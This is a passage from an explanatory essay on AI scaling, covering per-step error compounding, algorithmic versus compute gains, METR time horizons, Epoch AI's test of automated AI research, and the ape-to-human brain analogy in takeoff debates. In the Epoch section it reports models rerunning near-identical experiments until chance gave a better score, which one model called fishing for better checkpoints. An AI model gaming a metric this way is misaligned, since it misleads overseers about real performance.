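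That was a reasonable objection in December 2023. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 80.9 per cent of a cleaned-up subset of the same test. Some of that gain may come from memorization, since the problems and their solutions are public, but it is much too large for memorization to plausibly explain all of it.

A simple calculation shows how a small reduction in error can produce a large gain like this. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

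p^n

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, it completes a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. At 0.999, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and the longest task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. On a graph of accuracy per step, the improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent would be hard to see. Real models can also notice and repair some of their mistakes, which further improves their chances of finishing.

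This works as an explanation after the fact, but it can't be used to predict ability from a loss curve, because nobody knows how many steps a job contains or how much a given fall in loss improves the accuracy of each one. Scores on ability tests have a similar weakness. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that they can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. A small rise in score might mean a large improvement in practice or almost none. If so, the returns to scale can't be clearly stated, because there is no unit to measure them in.

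### What changed after GPT-3?

OpenAI made GPT-3 mainly by enlarging GPT-2. Later models improved for several reasons at once, so the record since 2020 is poor evidence about the effect of size alone.

Developers first added training on human preferences. People compared a model's answers, and the training procedure made the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI used this to turn its GPT-3 series into ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-4 followed in 2023 with far more pre-training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier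 GPT-4o.

Patel's characters had argued about this in advance. Skeptic said that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. Believer thought it would start to work once models were good enough to succeed occasionally. If a model completes a long proof once in a hundred tries, training can reward that success, and the rate might rise to ten in a hundred and then to ninety. Believer was right about tasks with checkable answers. Size also matters in this explanation, because a small model might never produce the first success.

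Still, this differs from what Branwen described in 2020, in which a larger network trained on one simple objective was supposed to be enough. Both the objective and the amount of computation that models use while answering have changed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute.

### Dividing the credit

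Researchers had tried to separate the effects of better algorithms and more compute before reasoning models appeared. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic improvements from 2012 to 2023 had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Over about ten years, the amount of compute used had grown by a factor of around ten million.

Gundlach's team tried to find out where the 22,000 came from by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the individual changes saved less than half of the compute. The separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain for the whole set was 7.9, so some of the improvements must overlap.

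They then used the scaling curves to estimate the gains at about 10^22 operations, the amount of training compute that their trend for notable models gives for 2023. The largest models, such as GPT-4, used far more. The gains multiply, so the shares in the last column are calculated from logarithms.

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
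| Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann's team advised | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

If this is right, progress in pre-training came mostly from one change of architecture and a great deal of compute, and most other inventions added little. That is fairly close to Believer's claim that the ancestors of primates acquired a good brain design that later grew. It is a problem for the view that size would have been enough with any design, since a developer who stayed with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times the compute.

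The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the factor of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure, and the difference may come from better training data or other changes that Gundlach's team didn't test.

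The value of the algorithms depends on the amount of compute, so comparing the factor of ten million for compute with the factor of 3,360 for algorithms does not show that compute deserves two-thirds of the credit. At 10^16 operations, the same inventions might have improved efficiency by a factor of only 20. The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing transformers that each send a token through only part of the network. Their efficiency improves by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

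This also affects forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if many of the best algorithms only help at new scales, algorithmic progress could slow sharply once developers can no longer increase training compute. Progress from new ideas may therefore still depend on continued scaling. Forecasts based on scaling, in turn, assume that the transformer will last or that researchers will keep finding designs at least as good.

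### How capable are models in late 2026?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then recorded which tasks each model could complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The fitted curve has the form

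chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds four times in five on tasks that take one hour.

In March 2025 the best time horizon, the length of task a model could complete, was about an hour. An earlier version of METR's chart showed this length doubling every four months. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models are improving rapidly at work relevant to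 AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

Models do less well when a task needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can check the answer. This unevenness counts against the simple view that scale raises every ability together. Models seem to improve most where training can reward them.

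The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

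Time horizons estimated from ordinary work are far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, the real horizons were roughly 10 minutes. Some of the gap could come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a different index into time horizons, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own office.

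Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent the kind of algorithm that drives progress in AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to devise a new training technique. The goal was to match the gain from a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that invention.

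On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after accounting for how much it slowed training. The idea seemed to come from older methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models had probably been trained on the paper but didn't match its results, so the idea was hard to implement as well as to come up with.

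This is one task with one target, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. But the kind of invention that accounts for most of the algorithmic gains in Gundlach's table still comes from people.

### The dispute over scaling

Researchers looking at this record disagree about whether scaling will suffice, partly because they mean different things by that. Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that an age of research had returned. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, but he didn't mean that larger models had stopped improving. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours but does less well in later life than a more talented student who practises for 100. In his view, models resemble the first student because developers have trained them heavily on tasks similar to the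 tests. The results in Epoch AI's office fit this complaint quite well.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that scaling up language models won't produce human-level intelligence. He thinks AI needs systems that learn an internal model of the physical world, largely from video, and use it to plan. He also argues that because a language model writes one token at a time, the chance that its answer is correct shrinks exponentially with length. This is the p^n calculation again, which assumes that models can't recover from mistakes and that the error rate stays constant. Models that work for many hours on a software task evidently do recover, or make very few errors, so the argument no longer seems to rule out that kind of work. LeCun could still be right about robots and other machines that have to deal with the physical world.

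In a December 2025 interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone raised an objection that bears directly on the primate brain. He suggested that AI researchers have concentrated on the brain's architecture and neglected what it is trained to do. A language model has one simple objective during pre-training, but Marblestone thinks evolution built many specialised objectives into older parts of the brain, and that these steer what the cortex learns at each stage of life. For example, an inborn circuit might make a baby flinch at something that scuttles. The cortex learns to predict the flinch, and later the word "spider" is enough to cause alarm.

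If Marblestone is right, a larger cortex helped our ancestors because a good set of teaching signals was already in place. Counting neurons would then miss an essential part of the design. The theory is plausible, but researchers don't yet know most of these signals or how much they contribute. It also fits the recent history of AI fairly well, because much of the progress since 2024 came from rewarding models for new things.

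Patel's views have changed a lot since his 2023 essay containing the primate argument. In that essay, he gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce human-level AI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, where answers can be checked, and he thinks much of AI research is similar.

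In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel maintains his earlier criticism that models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. But he expects automated researchers to speed up progress enough to overcome such problems. This differs from Believer's claim about primates because it allows that the present design may be inadequate and relies on AI to help find a better one. Epoch AI's experiment is the most direct evidence against Patel's expectation so far, though a weak result in October 2026 is only limited evidence about models a year or two later.

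The remaining disagreement is large but not absolute. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI improving AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent, and neither estimate depends on the number of neurons in a chimpanzee's brain.

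### From analogy to experiment

In 2020, few results showed what a much larger network could do. GPT-3 was a striking result, but nobody had trained a model with a thousand times its compute. The human brain was useful as an example of a large network that worked, and neuron counts across primates suggested that it did not differ in any mysterious way from smaller primate brains.

Developers have since trained such models. Researchers can now measure directly whether more compute makes a network better at programming, and those results should count for far more than an inference from monkey brains. The results support much of what Branwen predicted, since models built around one general architecture have become competent at a very wide range of tasks. They also show that larger pre-training runs were only part of the cause.

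The brain comparison is still informative about abilities that AI models don't yet have. For example, no existing model can learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, as a person does, so experiments on current models can't yet show whether a larger version could. People prove that some physical system can learn that way. But their example doesn't show whether a bigger transformer would gain the ability or whether it requires a different learning method. People learn from far fewer words than these models do, which is, if anything, a reason to suspect that a different method is needed.

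## What does the step from ape to human suggest about AI beyond human level?

The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do things far beyond a chimpanzee's abilities, such as travel to the Moon. Some writers infer that a similarly modest increase in scale could take AI as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. This extrapolates further from the evidence than the argument that scaling could bring AI to human level, because we know of no animal more intelligent than humans.

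A related argument concerns how quickly AI would pass through the human range. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Measured in neurons or in the evolution it took, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, though people tend to treat the two as about equal. AI that improves steadily from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might therefore go from the level of an ordinary person to Einstein's in very little time.

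Programs that play Go took much longer. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that they improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. They spent decades within the range of human players, reaching the level of good amateurs by 2012, before AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016. How long AI stays in the human range evidently depends on the task and on how much effort people put into it.

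### More than a bigger brain

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, wrote that we can learn very little from our larger brains, because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that they lie in how the brain processes information. He reasoned that organs can change size quickly when selection favours it, so humans would have evolved much sooner if enlarging an early hominin's brain fourfold had been enough to produce one. Yudkowsky is nonetheless often taken to mean that size alone made the difference.

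Yudkowsky is right that something held back the growth of hominin brains, since they grew far more slowly than selection could have enlarged them. The constraint could have been missing algorithms, as he thinks, but it could also have been a shortage of food, dangerous births, or a way of life in which slightly more intelligence brought little advantage.

Yudkowsky also argued that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking had little value, selection would favour a smaller brain and save the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so each additional gram must have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky compared this to cheaper lighting, which can lead people to spend more on light overall. However, brains would also have grown if calories had become easier to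 get, even with the same algorithms, and cooking may have had that effect.

He argued that the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't require a brain a hundred times as large, which counts against the view that every small gain in intelligence takes an enormous increase in hardware. Each improvement also didn't take ten times as long as the one before, so he saw no sign of diminishing returns. He admitted that this was hard to quantify.

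The forecast of a leap beyond human level also depends on AI improving itself. Natural selection improved hominin brains from outside, at a fairly steady rate, while a capable enough AI could work on its own design. Each gain would then help it find the next, a process that the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965. Suppose each improvement makes possible another one k times as large. If k is 0.9, the total gain levels off at ten times the first improvement. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement after the first is about 117 times as large as the first.

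The outcome therefore depends on whether k is above or below 1. Human evolution provides no measurement of k, because no hominin could redesign its own brain. Yudkowsky inferred a high value from the lack of diminishing returns in the fossil record, but that is weak evidence.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano replied to the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being one technology among many to transforming the world. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would require growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now.

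He replied that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. When a process optimises one quantity, that quantity tends to improve gradually, while others can change abruptly. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and technological ability jumped as a side effect. AI developers will be continually trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more smoothly.

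Christiano added that the plausibility of this story limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose evolution had a 30 per cent chance of producing such a jump even if ability always grows smoothly when people try to improve it. Seeing the jump can then multiply by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the odds that intelligence inherently grows in jumps. Someone who gave that idea a 20 per cent chance beforehand should give it no more than about 45 per cent afterwards.

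Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of our impact on the world. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also build nuclear power stations. Since evolution can add only a limited number of genes at a time, he argued, a small change to something like a chimpanzee must have made many fields accessible at once. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance when he noted that AI development differs from evolution and then assumed that AI progress would therefore be smooth.

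*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's reply. One is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along. The other is that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. The essay also considers whether some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at building on each other's knowledge. A commenter on the essay accepts that such changes probably existed, but says the important question is whether developers would overlook their equivalents in AI. Evolution could fail to select for them because culture doesn't immediately help an animal reproduce.

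Developers sometimes get abilities by accident too, as OpenAI did when GPT-3 turned out to be able to translate. But companies test each new model for useful abilities and put money into whatever works. The length of the tasks that models can complete has since grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, as Christiano would expect. This trend doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who allows for smooth graphs up to a threshold.

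*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a more specific explanation for the human jump. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in capability. Before culture, animals could pass on very little of what they had learned. Culture removed that bottleneck, and progress became vastly faster. The essay concludes that we shouldn't expect a similar jump in AI, because the bottleneck was unique to evolution.

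Language models already start from the written record, which is the best reason to doubt that the leap from ape to human will repeat. But AI has a similar bottleneck. A model that spends a week solving a problem usually retains nothing it learned, and its successors benefit only if developers include the results in their training. If developers found a reliable way for millions of copies to pool what they learn, progress could speed up sharply, for much the same reason it did in humans.

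### Elephants and dinosaurs

Christiano thinks chimpanzees and humans differ mainly in brain size, or in the number of neurons, perhaps counting only those in the cortex. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, elephants aren't as intelligent as people. An elephant already feeds an enormous body, so extra neurons would take a smaller share of its energy, and its head is already large enough to hold them. Large dinosaurs had the same advantages. Since neither became intelligent, he concluded that they lacked algorithms that make additional neurons worth having.

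An exchange between Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky includes a rough comparison of the benefits of intelligence with the energy it requires. Shulman put the correlation between IQ and success at work at 0.6 or more for scientists and about 0.2 for simple manual labour. For an elephant or an orca, the correlation might be 0.1 or less, so extra intelligence would do them a quarter to a tenth as much good. But an elephant is about 40 times as heavy as a person, and energy use rises with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of body mass, so an elephant uses 12 to 16 times as much energy as we do. By these figures, the benefit to elephants of a human-sized increase in brainpower should still have outweighed the extra energy required.

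Shulman's better explanation was that the tightly packed neurons of primates and birds were a "hardware" innovation, and that these animals did not necessarily have better software. Sparser neurons also slow a brain down because signals have to travel further. He leaned towards thinking that size, experience and goals explain most differences in intelligence, as they seem to in machine learning, but he said that his explanations for the large animals "still are not fully satisfying".

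The neuron counts weaken Yudkowsky's argument. An elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours, so elephants don't show what a human number of cortical neurons would do with an elephant's algorithms. Yudkowsky could ask why elephants didn't evolve smaller neurons. Christiano answered that evolution often fails to produce things that are metabolically possible. Birds evolved small, clever brains that use little energy, but primates never did.

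Christiano also used the correlation between brain size and test scores in people to estimate that a human with a chimpanzee-sized brain would fall about four standard deviations below average, at an IQ of 40. He thought chimpanzees might be close to that level. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 often have brain damage, so they don't show what a healthy smaller brain could do. This objection is fair, and it applies to any attempt to place other species on a human scale.

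When Ajeya Cotra questioned Yudkowsky, his position turned out to be closer to Christiano's than it had seemed. He was confident that hominins had better algorithms than dinosaurs or elephants. He was less sure that there was a major innovation after our line split from the chimpanzees', though he expected many smaller ones. Cotra then asked why he still thought the decisive innovation in AI was yet to come. If evolution found a design that scales well long before humans appeared, the equivalent in AI might be neural networks themselves, or the method of training them, and developers might already have it.

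Yudkowsky suggested that if systems like GPT-3 stopped improving until someone found a new architecture, that would favour the view that humans differ from apes in kind. Christiano doubted that architecture mattered so much and guessed that a well-tuned LSTM, an older kind of network, would lag only about threefold behind a transformer. Gundlach's team later measured much larger gaps, which suggests that Christiano was wrong.

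Shulman said he would also take Yudkowsky's view more seriously if a single discovery, with no increase in scale, suddenly bent the graphs of AI performance in programming or hard mathematics, and if its effect was much larger than the transformer's. The jump in mathematics scores that came with the first reasoning model, o1, looks like such a bend. But by Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a much smaller increase in compute than the transformer was. So far, new ideas have mattered more than Christiano expected, but none has had an effect as large as Shulman described.

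### One larger mind or many?

If AI reaches human level, developers could make each system larger or run more copies of it. Jacob Cannell argues for more copies running at higher speed. He estimates that humans get about ten times a chimpanzee's effective training, and he thinks the crucial change was language, which let each person learn from everyone before them. Useful experience then grew with the population instead of being limited to one lifetime. In his view, a brain larger than ours would gain new skills but would not bring a change comparable to language, and the greatest advantage of digital minds will be speed.

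A critic told Cannell that one human would do far better science than any number of chimpanzees working together at enormous speed, and asked why a mind with a brain three times the size of ours wouldn't similarly outdo a crowd of ordinary people. The critic argued that if scaling made language possible on the way from ape to human, it would be odd for further scaling to make nothing new possible. Cannell replied that further transitions were possible, but that enlarging a brain wouldn't automatically bring them about.

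The chimpanzee example is less decisive than it looks, because chimpanzees can't explain ideas to each other and so can't combine their work. A thousand people can divide up a problem and check each other's results, so adding human-level minds is much more useful than adding chimpanzees. But numbers can't always replace ability. Yudkowsky cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against "The World", a large team of opponents.

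Much depends on how hard the problem is for each member of the crowd. If N people work independently and each has a chance p of finding the crucial idea, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100,000 people has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an idea, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. If each person's chance is one in a billion, the group has about one chance in 10,000, and if the idea is beyond anyone's grasp, adding people won't help. Those who favor a larger mind over more people have to believe that important problems of the last two kinds exist. It is hard to tell from the history of science whether they do, since we mostly know about the problems people have solved.

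A model with three times the parameters takes about three times as much computation per token, so the computation needed to run one large model could run only about three smaller ones. Training the large model costs more, but developers pay for that once and can then copy the result.

Yudkowsky had considered the idea of a one-time gain in 2013. He accepted that humans probably crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, and that no species can cross the same threshold twice. But he doubted that we had fully crossed it. Unlike AI systems, people can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. The printing press also seems to have sped up progress long after speech and writing existed, which suggests that there was still much to gain from better communication. He also noted that humans are a very young species. The first species able to build a technological civilisation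 probably has little more than the minimum ability needed, so it would be surprising if it had also reached the maximum possible.

### Which limits would machines share?

Biological brains may be fairly close to the largest useful size. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimated that a primate brain's processing capacity would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours. The estimate comes from how brain tissue scales in monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows almost in proportion to the whole brain, with an exponent of 0.985. White matter, the wiring, grows faster, with an exponent of 1.241, so it takes up a larger share of bigger brains. In a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, it would fill about half the volume.

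If V is the volume of the brain, Hofman's figures imply roughly that

space left for everything outside the cortex = V − 0.42V^0.985 − 0.071V^1.241

In Hofman's model, the volume of the brain outside the cortex is largest when the whole brain is around 3,600 cubic centimetres. It falls to zero near 8,800, where the brain would be all cortex. The model doesn't measure processing, but Hofman treats the peak as the limit on processing power because he thinks the cortex needs those other parts to integrate information.

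The peak is also very sensitive to the amount of wiring. It would move to about 5,700 cubic centimetres if the white matter term were 10 per cent smaller, and to about 2,400 if the term were 10 per cent larger. An error of that size is quite possible, since the same curve gives a human brain about 41 per cent white matter, while Hofman puts the real share at about 35 per cent. He also assumes that the basic design stays the same and no new structures evolve.

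Hofman cites another model, by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, which puts the best brain size at about twice the present human one. In this model, the human brain's capacity to process information is 20 to 30 per cent below the optimum, so the ideal brain would process only 25 to 43 per cent more. If that is right, evolution could not have repeated the step from ape to human simply by enlarging the brain again.

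Sending signals is a large part of the problem. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. A brain therefore has to use four times the energy to send signals twice as fast. Axons also can't become much thinner, because below about 150 to 200 nanometres, random movements in a single ion channel can make them fire by accident.

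Some of these limits have counterparts in computers.

| Limit | In brains | In machines |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | An animal has to find enough food | Developers have to pay for electricity and build the supply |
| Birth | The head has to fit through the birth canal | None |
| Early death | Slow learners may die before they reproduce | None |
| Signal delay | The fastest axons take 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross the cortex | Light takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre of optical fibre |
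| Connections | Wiring takes up a growing share of the brain | Moving data between chips takes time and energy |
| Unreliable parts | Very thin axons fire by accident | Very small transistors vary unpredictably |

A given distance delays signals far less in a machine than in a brain. In the millisecond a fast signal takes to cross the cortex, light in a fibre travels 200 kilometres. But chips also work much faster than neurons. A chip running at a billion cycles a second goes through 5,000 cycles while a signal travels one kilometre, so a large network can still spend much of its time waiting for data.

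In both brains and neural networks, the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of units. Brains cope by keeping most connections short and dividing the work among specialised areas. Engineers can similarly send each token through only part of a network. They can also replace the chips, the cables or the whole design, whereas evolution can only modify existing animals. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that he expects diminishing returns in brains rather than a hard limit. The same seems likely for machines.

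### How far one example can take us

Food supply, childbirth and slow nerve signals help explain why human brains are the size they are, but they have little to do with how intelligent a mind could be. This is good evidence against a natural ceiling at human level, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the largest brain an ape could feed also reached the limit of what any system could understand.

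The step from ape to human is poor evidence of how much capability a given increase in size would add. Brain size, wiring, childhood and culture all changed together in one lineage, so nobody can say what a fourfold increase in size achieved by itself. Even if we knew, the next fourfold increase might add less, or more. Forecasts that assume another leap of the same size are extrapolating a trend from a single observation.

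Go is one case where AI continued past the level of the best human player. By Christiano's reading of DeepMind's results, a later program was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won. An AI system that designs drugs or studies the climate has to wait for evidence from the world, and making it larger would not remove the need for experiments.
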